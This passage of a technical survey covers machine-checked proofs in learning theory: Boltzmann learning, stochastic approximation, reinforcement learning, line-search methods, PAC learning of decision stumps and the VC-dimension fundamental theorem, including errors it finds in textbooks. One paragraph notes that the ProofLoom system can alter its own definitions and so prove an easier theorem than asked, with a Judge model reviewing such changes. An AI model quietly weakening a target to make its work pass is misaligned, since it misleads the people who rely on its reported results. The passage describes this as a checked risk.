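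The weights in the example come from Hebbian learning, which stores patterns as stable states. For one pattern p, it sets each w_uv to p_u·p_v. The example stores p = (1, −1, 1). For several patterns, it adds up the weights computed for each one. Cipollina and colleagues proved that if m patterns are pairwise orthogonal (the entrywise products of any two sum to zero) and m is less than the number of neurons n, then the weight matrix multiplies each pattern by n − m. This factor is positive, so every sign stays the same and all the patterns are stable.

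Patterns that aren't orthogonal can interfere. If the three-neuron network also stores (1, 1, 1), the weights become w₁₂ = 0, w₁₃ = 2 and w₂₃ = 0. Neuron 2 then has a sum of zero and always updates to 1, so the network loses the first pattern.

### Boltzmann machines and what they learn

A Boltzmann machine is a Hopfield network with random updates, and its neurons usually take the values 0 and 1. If switching a neuron on would raise the energy by ΔE, the neuron comes on with probability 1/(1 + exp(ΔE/T)), where T is called the temperature. For ΔE = 1, the probability is 27% at T = 1 and 0.0045% at T = 0.1. Cipollina and colleagues proved that the random update approaches the Hopfield rule as T goes to zero.

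The machine never settles on one state, but the probabilities of its states can settle. The Boltzmann distribution π gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). For a machine that picks a neuron at random for each update, the main Lean theorem has four conclusions:

- in equilibrium, moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions
- every state has a positive probability of staying the same, which rules out fixed cycles
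- every state can eventually lead to every other
- exactly one distribution stays unchanged by the updates.

The first conclusion implies that the updates leave π unchanged, so π is the distribution in the fourth conclusion. A standard theorem on finite Markov chains then shows that the machine approaches π from any starting state. Cipollina and colleagues list a general formal version of that theorem as future work. To prove that the distribution is unique, they wrote the first Lean proof of the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices without negative entries. That proof makes up about a third of their 16,000 lines.

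Boltzmann learning changes the weights to make given patterns more probable. For a single pattern a, Cipollina and colleagues proved that

∂ log π(a) / ∂w_uv = (1/T) · (a_u·a_v − the average of a_u·a_v under π).

If two neurons are both on in the pattern but seldom on together when the machine runs freely, learning strengthens their connection. The proofs also show that the loss, −log π(a), is convex, and that a learning step lowers it unless the pattern and the machine already have the same averages.

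These theorems cover only one pattern at a time and machines without hidden neurons. They don't show that repeated steps converge. This loss has no minimum for the weights to converge to, because more extreme thresholds can always bring the pattern's probability closer to 1 without reaching it.

The average under π is slow to compute, so people often use contrastive divergence, which starts at the pattern and runs only k rounds of updates. Cipollina and colleagues proved that its learning direction approaches the exact one as k goes to infinity. Their theorem doesn't bound the error for a small fixed k.

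### Step sizes for noisy gradients

Large networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few random examples at each step. The simplest case is estimating the mean μ of a random quantity Y by minimizing the average of ½(x − Y)². After drawing a value yₙ, SGD sets

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙ(xₙ − yₙ).

With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, xₙ is the ordinary average of the draws and converges to μ. With a constant step size of 0.1, xₙ never stops fluctuating, and its standard deviation remains about 23% of Y's. If the steps shrink too fast, for example 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, xₙ on average gets only halfway from its starting point to μ, however long the procedure runs.

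In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave conditions that rule out both problems:

aₙ → 0, Σ aₙ = ∞, Σ aₙ² < ∞.

Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, used Coq to prove a more general result by Aryeh Dvoretzky from 1956. It concerns any process Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Wₙ, where Tₙ is the step without noise and Wₙ is the noise. Xₙ converges to a target x* with probability 1 if:

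- given the history so far, each Wₙ has mean zero, and the sum of the averages of Wₙ² is finite
- |Tₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) − x*| ≤ max(αₙ, (1 + βₙ)|xₙ − x*| − γₙ) for every possible history, where the sequences αₙ, βₙ and γₙ are non-negative, αₙ → 0, Σ βₙ < ∞ and Σ γₙ = ∞.

Without noise, each step must move the process γₙ closer to the target unless it is already within αₙ of it. The term βₙ allows some movement away from the target.

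Vajjha and colleagues also proved a version with (1 + βₙ − γₙ)|xₙ − x*| as the second term in the maximum, which applies directly to the example. Without noise, a step multiplies the distance to μ by 1 − aₙ, so αₙ and βₙ can be zero and γₙ can be aₙ. The noise term aₙ(yₙ − μ) has variance proportional to aₙ². The Robbins–Monro conditions on the two sums therefore match the theorem's conditions.

SGD was one of Vajjha and colleagues' motivating examples, but their theorem is about a single real number, and a network has many weights. The condition on Tₙ also excludes any loss whose gradient is zero at a point other than x*. Without noise, gradient descent would stay at that point, but the theorem requires steps from there to keep moving toward x*.

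### Reinforcement learning with known probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier Coq library from the same project. The library proves convergence for two methods that have no step size. Both assume a finite number of states and actions, with known rewards and transition probabilities.

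Value iteration estimates the total future reward V(s) from each state s. A reward n steps ahead counts gⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where g is a discount factor below 1. The method starts with V = 0 and repeats the update

V(s) ← the maximum over actions of the average of (reward + g · V(next state)).

For example, if there is one state and every step earns 1, the true value with g = 0.9 is 10, and the estimates are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. The update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most g. With g = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its original size. The theorem is that V converges to the value of the best policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

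Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of each state under the current policy and choosing the best action in each state according to those values. CertRL proves that the new policy is never worse in any state. There are only finitely many policies, so the improvement must end.

A program that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn from experience, as in Q-learning. Q-learning's updates have noise and step sizes, so the team turned to Dvoretzky's theorem. In 2022 they still planned to use it for a proof about Q-learning. In 2025 Zhang formalized convergence results for reinforcement learning from random experience.

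### Losses that aren't convex

A loss is convex if no straight line between two points on its graph passes below the graph. Any point where a convex loss has zero gradient is a global minimum. *OptProver* (2026) describes Lean's Optlib library, which has convergence proofs for gradient descent and several related methods on convex losses. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) adds a Lean version of a new theorem about SGD for such losses.

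Deep networks generally have losses that aren't convex. For instance, the two-layer network w₂·w₁·x, trained on the single example x = 1 and y = 1, has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is zero at (1, 1), but the gradient is also zero at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. If gradient descent starts at (0.5, −0.5) with η = 0.1, the weights remain opposite numbers and shrink toward zero, so the gradient vanishes while the loss falls only from 1.56 toward 1.

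The textbook *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) explains that without convexity, one can generally expect convergence only to stationary points, where the gradient is zero. The same restriction applies to formal theorems about general non-convex losses.

Zhang and Shum (2026), in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean*, studied gradient descent that chooses its own step size by backtracking. It tries a large step and keeps shrinking it until the loss falls by enough. The theorem assumes that the loss f has a lower bound m and that its gradient has a Lipschitz constant L. Under further conditions on the steps, with constants c₁ and c₂ between 0 and 1, each step lowers the loss by at least c‖∇f‖², where c = c₁(1 − c₂)/L. The loss can't fall below m, so adding up all the steps gives

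Σ ‖∇f(w_k)‖² ≤ (f(w₀) − m)/c.

If c = 0.001 and the loss starts 1 above m, the sum is at most 1,000, so at least one of the first 100,000 gradients has length 0.1 or less. The final theorem is that for every ε > 0, some step has a gradient shorter than ε.

The Lean theorem is much weaker than it looks because it assumes that the negative gradient is a descent direction at every point, which is false wherever the gradient is zero. It therefore excludes every loss that attains its minimum, even w². It can still apply to a function such as softplus, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Zhang and Shum also assume the Wolfe conditions, which ensure that each step reduces the loss by enough and isn't too short. They prove that backtracking meets the first condition, but they don't prove that it meets the second.

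An earlier version had worse problems, including a false axiom. It assumed that ‖x‖² = x·x, but used Mathlib's default length for lists of numbers, which is the largest absolute entry. For x = (1, 1), the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Zhang and Shum replaced the axiom with a proof for the ordinary Euclidean length.

*Formalization of Algorithms for Optimization with Block Structures* (Li and Bai, 2025) gives machine-checked convergence proofs for methods that update groups of variables in turn. The formalization includes the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat a function can be near a stationary point. Mathematicians use this property to show that a method converges to a single stationary point rather than moving among several.

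The largest set of results comes from an AI system that translates published algorithms and their proofs into Lean. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports 33 completed developments with 490,693 lines of Lean and no gaps marked `sorry`. These include STORM, SPIDER and PAGE, three relatives of SGD that reuse earlier gradients to reduce noise. The published theorems for these methods cover non-convex losses, but they too bound the size of the gradient rather than the loss.

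Certigrad's theorem shows that the sampled gradient is correct on average at fixed weights, but during training the weights depend on earlier random draws. To apply the theorem at those weights, a proof about SGD must also show that the new draw is independent of the earlier ones and that the relevant averages exist. Papers often skip this step. Wang and colleagues give a similar step as an example of what their system has to prove.

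The system can change its definitions when a proof gets stuck, so it might prove an easier theorem. A language model called Judge reviews these changes. In a test on 43 difficult cases, removing Judge raised the number of incorrect repairs from one to six. Human raters gave the system's work on five research papers an average of 6.4 out of 7 for faithfulness and completeness.

Wang and colleagues also found 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the published sources. One concerns sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. SAM's theorem about performance on new data assumes that random changes of a certain size to the weights don't lower the loss on average, but its proof uses this assumption for smaller changes. In their counterexample, the loss is 0.4 without changes, 0.473 on average with the larger changes and 0.382 with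 the smaller ones. The corrected theorem makes the assumption for the smaller changes.

Even a theorem that training reaches a small gradient may not apply to a deep network, because it usually assumes that the gradient has a single Lipschitz constant over all weights. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has no such constant, because its second derivative with respect to w₁ is 2w₂², which grows without limit as w₂ does. A constant exists on any bounded region of weights, but using it requires a proof that training stays in that region.

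## PAC learnability of decision stumps

A training procedure can provably converge and still return a function that does badly on new data, like the lookup table in the first section. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a definition of successful learning based on the true error. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) proves in Lean that a very simple learner meets a version of this definition. *Lean, machine learning, and internships* (Tristan, 2019) recounts that the project began in 2019 as an experiment to see how far three people could get in a summer. The textbook proof fits on a page, but the versions in two standard textbooks are wrong.

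### What PAC learnable means

Let X be the set of possible inputs, and let H be a hypothesis class whose functions label each input 0 or 1. An unknown function f gives the true labels. The class H is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm A and a function g with the following property:

Given at least g(ε, δ) examples drawn independently from μ and labelled by f, A returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function in H whose true error is at most ε. This holds for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution μ on X, and every f that some function in H matches with zero error.

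"Approximately correct" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for unlucky samples, such as one that repeats the same input over and over.

One has to choose A and g before knowing μ or f, so the same number of examples must be enough for every distribution. If g could depend on μ, a lookup table would succeed on any distribution over finitely many inputs, because a large enough sample would include nearly all of them.

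The definition does not limit A's running time, though some authors also require it to be polynomial. It does require that some function in H label everything correctly. Agnostic PAC learning drops that condition and requires the learner only to find a function nearly as good as the best one in H. Tassarotti and colleagues left the agnostic case for future work.

### A threshold for a blood test

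Suppose a disease is present exactly when the level of some protein in the blood is at most t, but nobody knows t. A decision stump is a function that labels an input 1 if the input is at most some threshold and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis class contains one stump for every non-negative real number, so the class is infinite and the finite-class bound from the first section doesn't apply.

The learner sets its threshold h to the largest example with label 1, or to 0 if there is none. If the ill patients in the sample have levels of 2.1, 3.4 and 4.0, and the healthy ones have 5.2 and 7.7, then h = 4.0. If the true threshold t is 4.6, the stump will mislabel future patients with levels above 4.0 and up to 4.6. The true error is the probability that a new patient falls in that range. It can be tiny even if h is far from t, as long as few patients have levels in between.

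This learner depends on every label being right. If someone records a healthy patient with a level of 9 as ill, h jumps to at least 9, and no number of correct examples can lower it.

### How many examples are enough

With N examples, the learner meets the definition if

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so 59 examples are enough to get a true error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. This holds for any threshold and any distribution of protein levels. Increasing accuracy takes more extra examples than increasing confidence. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises N only to 135, whereas lowering ε to 0.01 instead raises it to 299.

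Tassarotti and colleagues state the theorem slightly differently in prose, requiring n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1 and drawing n examples. For ε = δ = 0.05 that gives 58, which is one too few. Suppose μ is uniform between 0 and 1 and t = 0.5. The error exceeds 0.05 exactly when no example falls between 0.45 and 0.5, which has probability 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, with 58 examples. For ε = δ = 0.5, the prose formula requires no examples.

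The Lean theorem has the same formula but is correct, because its type `vec A n` holds n + 1 entries of type A. When n is 58, there are 59 examples, and the last step of the proof shows that (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ δ. The error probably arose in translating the theorem from Lean to prose. The kernel checks only the Lean statement, so a reader who relies on the English version can still use one example too few.

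### An interval that may not exist

The usual proof first shows that the learned threshold h is at most the true threshold t, since every example with label 1 is at most t. The learner therefore mislabels a new input x only if h < x ≤ t.

If inputs with label 1 have total probability at most ε, the error can't exceed ε, whatever the sample. Otherwise, the proof takes a point θ to the left of t such that the interval from θ to t has probability exactly ε. Any example in this interval has label 1, so if the sample contains one, h ≥ θ. All the errors then lie inside the interval, so their total probability is at most ε. Each example misses the interval with probability 1 − ε, so all N miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The bound on N makes this at most δ.

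The mistake is in the choice of θ. In Tassarotti and colleagues' counterexample, μ gives 0 and 1 with probability ½ each, with t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Any interval that ends at 0.5 has probability ½ if it includes 0, and probability 0 otherwise. No interval has probability 0.25, so the θ in the proof doesn't exist. The counterexample doesn't refute the theorem, because the learner always returns 0 here and makes no errors.

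The proof works for continuous distributions, where an interval's probability grows smoothly as the interval gets longer. But PAC learnability must hold for every distribution, including discrete ones. Any measurement stored on a computer has only finitely many possible values, so its distribution is discrete and the proof does not cover it.

### Two intervals instead of one

The repair is to define θ as a supremum, the least upper bound of a set of numbers:

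θ = sup { d : Pr(d ≤ x ≤ t) ≥ ε }.

The set isn't empty, because this part of the proof assumes that inputs up to t have probability more than ε. No number in it exceeds t, so the supremum exists. The single equation in the faulty proof then becomes two inequalities:

- Pr(θ ≤ x ≤ t) ≥ ε
- Pr(θ < x ≤ t) ≤ ε

For the first inequality, take a sequence of points d in the set that increases to θ. Each interval from d to t has probability at least ε, and the intervals shrink to the closed interval [θ, t]. The probabilities of a shrinking sequence of sets converge to the probability of their intersection, so [θ, t] also has probability at least ε. For the second, take a sequence of points d that decreases to θ from above. These points are outside the set, so each interval from d to t has probability less than ε. The intervals grow to the half-open interval (θ, t], whose probability is therefore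 at most ε.

The proof needs the closed interval [θ, t] to be large enough that each example misses it with probability at most 1 − ε, and the half-open interval (θ, t] to be small enough to limit the error. If some example lands in [θ, t], then h ≥ θ, so the learner labels θ correctly and can only make errors in (θ, t].

For the coin, θ = 0. The closed interval has probability ½, which is above 0.25, and the half-open one has probability 0, which is below it. The Lean proof doesn't need θ here because it first checks whether (0, t] has probability at most ε. That interval leaves out 0 because the learner never mislabels it. θ is needed if the coin gives 1 or 2 instead and t = 1.5. Then θ = 1, and the proof bounds the chance of failure by 0.75ᴺ. The actual chance is 0.5ᴺ, since the learner fails only if every example is 2.

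This step was the hardest part of the proof to formalize. Kearns and Vazirani's *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994) and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) both choose an interval with exactly the required probability. *Foundations of Machine Learning*, by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, defines θ correctly but describes the two inequalities only as "not hard to see". The original 1989 proof also defines θ correctly but doesn't show that the definition works.

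These textbooks all treat a two-dimensional version, in which the learner looks for a rectangle and each side gets a quarter of the allowed error, and their proofs have the same gap. The errata to the third textbook's first printing had pointed out the mistake in Kearns and Vazirani before Tassarotti and colleagues noticed it. Tassarotti and colleagues caution against making too much of the gap, because each book later proves the result correctly from general theorems. Still, the mistake is in one of the first proofs that students of the subject read. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) report in *AI4SLT* that their much larger Lean project also exposed implicit assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks.

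### Which sets have a probability

The theorem gives the probability of the set of samples for which the learner's error is at most ε, but not every set has a probability. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, so that the probability of an interval is its length, and suppose shifting a set must leave its probability unchanged. The axiom of choice yields sets so irregular that no probability is consistent with both rules.

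Probability theory works with a chosen collection of sets, called measurable sets. The collection must be a σ-algebra, meaning it contains the whole space, the complement of each of its sets and the union of any sequence of them. For real numbers, the usual choice is the Borel sets, which are all the sets that can be built from intervals by taking complements and unions of sequences. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that map into it form a measurable set.

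In the stump theorem, one function maps each sample to a threshold, and another maps each threshold to its error. If both functions are measurable, the samples whose thresholds have error at most ε form a measurable set, so the probability in the theorem is well defined. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (Pestov, 2011) includes a similar condition in its definition of a learning rule. Tassarotti and colleagues leave the condition out of their definition, but they still had to prove it for their learner.

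The learner replaces every example labelled 0 with the number 0 and takes the maximum. The maximum of a list is at most c exactly when every entry is at most c, and such lists form a box, which is measurable. For a threshold h ≤ t, the error is

Pr(x ≤ t) − Pr(x ≤ h).

The second term never falls as h rises, so the thresholds for which it is at most c form an interval. A similar argument works for h > t. At the time, Mathlib lacked the general theorem behind this, that such monotone functions are measurable.

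Proofs of measurability make up about a quarter of the formalization. Most are routine, but one requires a choice that ordinary mathematical writing leaves implicit. Lists of numbers have two natural σ-algebras: the Borel σ-algebra on the space of lists, and the product of the Borel σ-algebras on the entries. Lean normally fills in the σ-algebra automatically, so the formalization has to specify which one to use. The two are the same for lists of real numbers, but they can differ for other spaces.

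### Why the learner returns a number

The definition of PAC learnability refers to the probability that the learning algorithm A returns a good function. This probability requires a σ-algebra on a set of functions, and there is no standard one. The σ-algebra should at least make h(x) measurable jointly in the function h and the input x, since training produces a random h and testing draws a random x. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no σ-algebra does this for the set of all measurable functions from the real numbers to {0, 1}.

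Tassarotti and colleagues avoid the problem by having the learner return the threshold. The threshold determines the stump, and it is a real number, so the Borel sets are already available. The same approach works for a neural network of fixed size, because its list of weights determines the function.

*Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) gives an example in which neglecting measurability leads to a false conclusion. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, the numbers between 0 and 1 have an ordering, unrelated to their size, in which only countably many numbers come before any given one. In the example, stumps are defined by this order, so the stump with threshold r gives label 1 to r and everything before it. (Ben-David leaves out r itself, but then the learner would mislabel its own largest positive example in this order.) The class also contains the function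 that labels everything 1, which we take to be the true one.

The learner again picks the largest positive example, but in the new order. Its stump fits the sample perfectly but gives label 1 to only countably many numbers. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, a countable set has probability zero, so the true error is 1, however large the sample. Each function in the class is measurable, and the class has VC dimension 1, as ordinary stumps do. The next section covers a theorem about VC dimension that would seem to guarantee that the learner succeeds.

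In this order, the set of pairs (x, y) with x before y isn't measurable, and the general theorem needs the probability of such sets. If the set were measurable, then for independently drawn x and y its probability would be ½ by symmetry. But fixing y gives probability 0, because only countably many numbers come before y, and fixing x gives probability 1, because all but countably many come after x. The stump proof fails here too, because it approaches θ through a sequence, and in this order every sequence of numbers has some number after all of them.

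Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, found that proofs of the general theorem often make measurability assumptions without stating them, and identified which ones a rigorous proof needs. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, then used Lean to show that one part of the proof works under a weaker condition, which allows a set that isn't Borel if it differs from a Borel set only within a set of probability zero. Lean has separate lemmas for the two kinds of set, so Gupta had to rework the proof to use the weaker condition.

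### Writing the sampling as a program

The Giry monad is a way to write a random procedure as a program whose meaning is a probability distribution. It has two basic operations. `ret x` is the distribution that always gives x. `bind μ f` draws x from the distribution μ and then draws from the distribution f(x). The probability that `bind μ f` assigns to an event E is the average, over x drawn from μ, of the probability that f(x) assigns to E:

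(bind μ f)(E) = ∫ f(x)(E) dμ(x).

People usually write this as `do x ← μ; f x`. For example, Tristan and colleagues draw a number p uniformly between 0 and 1, then toss a coin that gives 1 with probability p. The formula gives the probability of getting 1 as the integral of p from 0 to 1, which is ½.

The program draws examples one at a time and collects them in a list. The stump proof multiplies the probabilities that each example misses the interval, which requires the draws to be independent. Vajjha therefore proved that the resulting distribution over lists is the ordinary product distribution.

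In simplified notation, training and the final theorem look like this:

```lean
def trained (μ) (t) (n) : probability_measure ℝ≥0 :=
  do xs ← draws μ (n + 1);
     ret (choose (label_all t xs))

theorem choose_PAC : ∀ ε δ n,
  0 < ε → ε < 1 → 0 < δ → δ < 1 →
  n > log δ / log (1 - ε) - 1 →
  trained μ t n {h | error μ t h ≤ ε} ≥ 1 - δ
```

`trained` is the distribution of the learner's threshold, and the last line gives the probability that the threshold's error is at most ε. Only the line with `draws` introduces randomness. The learner, `choose`, is an ordinary function from a labelled list to a number, so one can prove facts about it for every list without mentioning probability.

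The proof requires that the learner's threshold is never greater than the target threshold t and never less than any positive example. Both facts have trivial proofs in Lean. A learner that put its threshold halfway between the largest positive example and the smallest negative one could land on either side of t, so its proof would have to bound the error on both sides.

The next lemma is about sets of samples. If (θ, t] has probability at most ε, then all the examples miss [θ, t] in every sample that leads to an error above ε. The proof uses probability over samples only after this lemma. Each example misses [θ, t] with probability at most 1 − ε, so by independence they all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. The measurability proofs are separate, but reasoning about the program requires them because the usual rules for rearranging `bind` and `ret` hold only for measurable functions.

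Working with `choose` as an ordinary function convinced the team to write as much of a random program as possible in that form, which led to the translator described in the section on gradients. The stump proof's repository, *stump-learnable*, works only with Lean 3.4.2, and Lean 3 code must be translated before it can be used in Lean 4.

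## VC dimension and the fundamental theorem of statistical learning

There are infinitely many decision stumps, so the finite-class bound doesn't apply to them, but 59 examples were enough to learn one. On any given sample, most stumps are interchangeable, because two thresholds with no example between them label the sample identically. In the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis used this idea to build a theory based on counting the labellings a class can produce on a sample instead of the functions in the class. Tassarotti and colleagues named this theory as a next step after their stump proof, and two Lean libraries, both largely written by AI, addressed it in 2026.

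### Shattering

A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of 0s and 1s to the points, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

A decision stump assigns the label 1 to every point up to a threshold and 0 to every point above it. Stumps shatter a single point, because the threshold can lie on either side of it. They don't shatter two points a < b, because no stump labels a with 0 and b with 1. The VC dimension of stumps is therefore 1.

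Functions that label an interval 1 and everything else 0 have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, since an interval can contain both points, either one alone, or neither. They cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in order, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable weights for stumps (one) and intervals (two), but not for every class. One counterexample is the class of functions with a single weight w that label x with 1 if sin(πwx) is negative and 0 otherwise. To give the points 2, 4 and 8 the labels 1, 0 and 1, we can write the labels as binary digits after the point and add a final 1, which gives w = 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. The products wx are then 1.375, 2.75 and 5.5, and their sines after multiplying by π are negative, positive and negative. The same method works for any labels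 on any number of successive powers of two, so this class has infinite VC dimension.

### Counting the labellings

The growth function π(m) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on m points. It can't exceed 2ᵐ. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a much smaller limit for a class of VC dimension d:

π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. On four points in increasing order, the two example classes reach this limit exactly:

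| Class | Labellings | Number | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| stumps | 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111 | 5 | 1 + 4 |
| intervals | 0000, and one for each run of neighbouring points | 11 | 1 + 4 + 6 |

Krapp and Wirth print the lemma with a sum that starts at i = 1, which omits the first term and would allow only 4 and 10 labellings. The looser bound they state next, (em/d)ᵈ, is correct, and for fixed d it grows like a power of m. On 100 points, intervals produce 5,051 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings.

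The lemma follows from the simpler claim that any set F of labellings shatters at least |F| subsets of the points, including the empty subset. Every shattered subset has at most d points, and the sum in the lemma is the number of subsets with at most d points.

The proof of the claim is a short induction on the number of points. Let A be the set of labellings that remain when the last point's label is erased from every labelling in F, and let B contain those that occurred with both labels on the last point. Then F has |A| + |B| members. For intervals on four points, A has seven members and B has four (000, 001, 011 and 111), which makes 11. By induction, A shatters at least |A| subsets, none of which contains the last point, and F shatters them too. B also shatters at least |B| subsets, and F still shatters each of these when the last point is added, because everything in B occurred with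 both labels. F therefore shatters at least |A| + |B| subsets.

Mathlib has both halves of this argument for finite families of sets, where each set contains the points labeled 1. One lemma shows that the family has at most as many sets as the subsets it shatters, and another, `card_shatterer_le_sum_vcDim`, bounds the number of shattered subsets by the sum of binomial coefficients up to the VC dimension. Ata Keskin added the claim about shattered subsets and the Sauer-Shelah lemma to Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs in 2022.

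### Four equivalent statements

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that, under certain measurability conditions, a class of functions with labels 0 and 1 is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Krapp and Wirth prove it for agnostic learning, which also allows noisy labels. Under conditions described below, these statements about a class H are equivalent:

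1. H has finite VC dimension.
2. H has uniform convergence: for all ε and δ there is a sample size beyond which, whatever the distribution, all training errors are within ε of the true errors with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Every learner that nearly minimizes the training error is a PAC learner.
4. H is PAC learnable.

Krapp and Wirth prove that each statement implies the next and that the last implies the first.

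Most of the work is in proving that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence. The proof for finite classes adds up the probabilities of one bad event per function, which doesn't work for an infinite class. Adding up over the labellings of the training sample doesn't work either. Suppose that the true function labels everything 1, and that for every finite set the class has a function that labels only the points in that set 1. For any sample, one of these functions labels exactly the sampled inputs 1, so it agrees with the true function there but may be wrong almost everywhere else.

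The proof therefore imagines a second sample of the same size, a device called symmetrization. If a function's training error is far from its true error, its errors on the two samples probably differ as well, and that difference depends only on how the function labels 2m points. There are at most π(2m) possibilities, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply again. Gupta (2026), in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, gives the result for m ≥ 8/ε² as

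Pr[ some h in H has a gap above ε ] ≤ 4 · π(2m) · exp(−mε²/8).

If the VC dimension is finite, π(2m) grows like a power of m. The exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than π(2m) grows, so the right side approaches zero. For stumps, π(2m) is 2m + 1, and with a million examples the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the VC dimension is infinite, π(2m) is 4ᵐ and the right side never becomes small.

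Krapp and Wirth did not aim for a tight bound. They bound the average of the largest gap and then apply Markov's inequality, which gives 19 points for the same million examples.

The next implication takes one line. Suppose that every training error is within ε/3 of the true error, and that the learner's function ĥ has a training error within ε/3 of the smallest possible. Then for every h in H,

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε/3 ≤ L̂(h) + 2ε/3 ≤ L(h) + ε.

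The fourth statement follows from the third if there is a learner that minimizes the training error. Such a learner exists because the training error on m examples can take only m + 1 values, so some function attains the minimum. The proof picks such a function for every sample but gives no way to compute it. *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem* (Kattermann and Krapp, 2026) studies learners that must be computable, for which finite VC dimension no longer characterizes learnability.

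The last implication is easiest to prove by contraposition. Suppose the VC dimension is infinite, and take any learner and any sample size m. Choose 2m points that H shatters, draw inputs uniformly from them, and label each point by tossing a coin. The sample reveals the labels of at most m points. On each of the others, the learner is wrong with probability ½, so its average error is at least ¼. Some labelling therefore gives an average error of at least ¼, and H contains a function that produces that labelling. Since no error exceeds 1, the learner's error is above ⅛ with probability at least 1/7. More data doesn't help, because the same argument applies with a larger shattered set.

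### The conditions that textbooks leave out

Krapp and Wirth call a class well-behaved if it meets their measurability conditions. Each function must label a measurable set of pairs (x, y) correctly, and for all large enough m the following two quantities must be measurable:

- U, the largest gap between true error and training error over all functions in H, as a function of the sample
- V, the largest difference between the errors on two samples over all functions in H, as a function of both samples.

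Even if each function in the class is measurable, U and V may not be, because they are suprema over a class that may be uncountable. The step from finite VC dimension to uniform convergence uses the averages of U and V, which are undefined if U and V aren't measurable. Uniform convergence can't be stated if U isn't measurable. The last two implications need neither condition.

The set of samples on which a learner succeeds may not be measurable, in which case it has no probability. Krapp and Wirth therefore define PAC learning to require only that this set contain a measurable set with probability at least 1 − δ.

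Most classes in use are well-behaved, but the theorem is false without some condition that ensures this. Ben-David's example of a class with VC dimension 1 and a learner that always fails relied on the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) gives an example that needs only the usual axioms. It uses a long chain of Borel sets instead of an ordering of the numbers. Each set in the chain has probability zero and contains all the earlier ones. The class has one function for each set, plus a function that labels everything 0 and another that labels everything 1.

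Their learner picks the first set in the chain that contains all the positive examples, if there is one. If the true label is always 1, this set fits the sample perfectly, but its true error is 1. The samples on which this happens have outer probability 1, which means every measurable set containing them has probability 1. This contradicts the third statement in the theorem. It may not contradict the fourth, because Campos and colleagues don't rule out that another learner succeeds on the same class.

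### The Formal Learning Theory Kernel

Gupta's library, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, contains 354 theorems in 21,522 lines, according to its home page, which describes the work as a "human-guided, AI-driven proof search". Despite its name, the library is unrelated to Lean's kernel. The page mentions one earlier attempt to formalize PAC learning with VC dimension, Google's formal-ml, which remained incomplete.

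The main result is called `fundamental_theorem`. Its Lean statement, in the documentation page *PAC Learning Theorems*, joins five claims about a class C:

| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | C is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite |
| 2 | the VC dimension is finite if and only if C has a finite compression scheme |
| 3 | the VC dimension is finite if and only if the Rademacher complexity tends to zero, uniformly over all distributions |
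| 4 | if C is PAC learnable, the number of examples needed lies between two limits |
| 5 | the VC dimension is finite if and only if, for some d, the growth function obeys the Sauer–Shelah limit for all m ≥ d |

A compression scheme keeps a few examples from a sample, possibly with some extra information, and uses them to reconstruct a function that fits the whole sample. For intervals, the smallest and largest positive examples are enough. Rademacher complexity, the subject of the next section, measures how well a class can match random labels.

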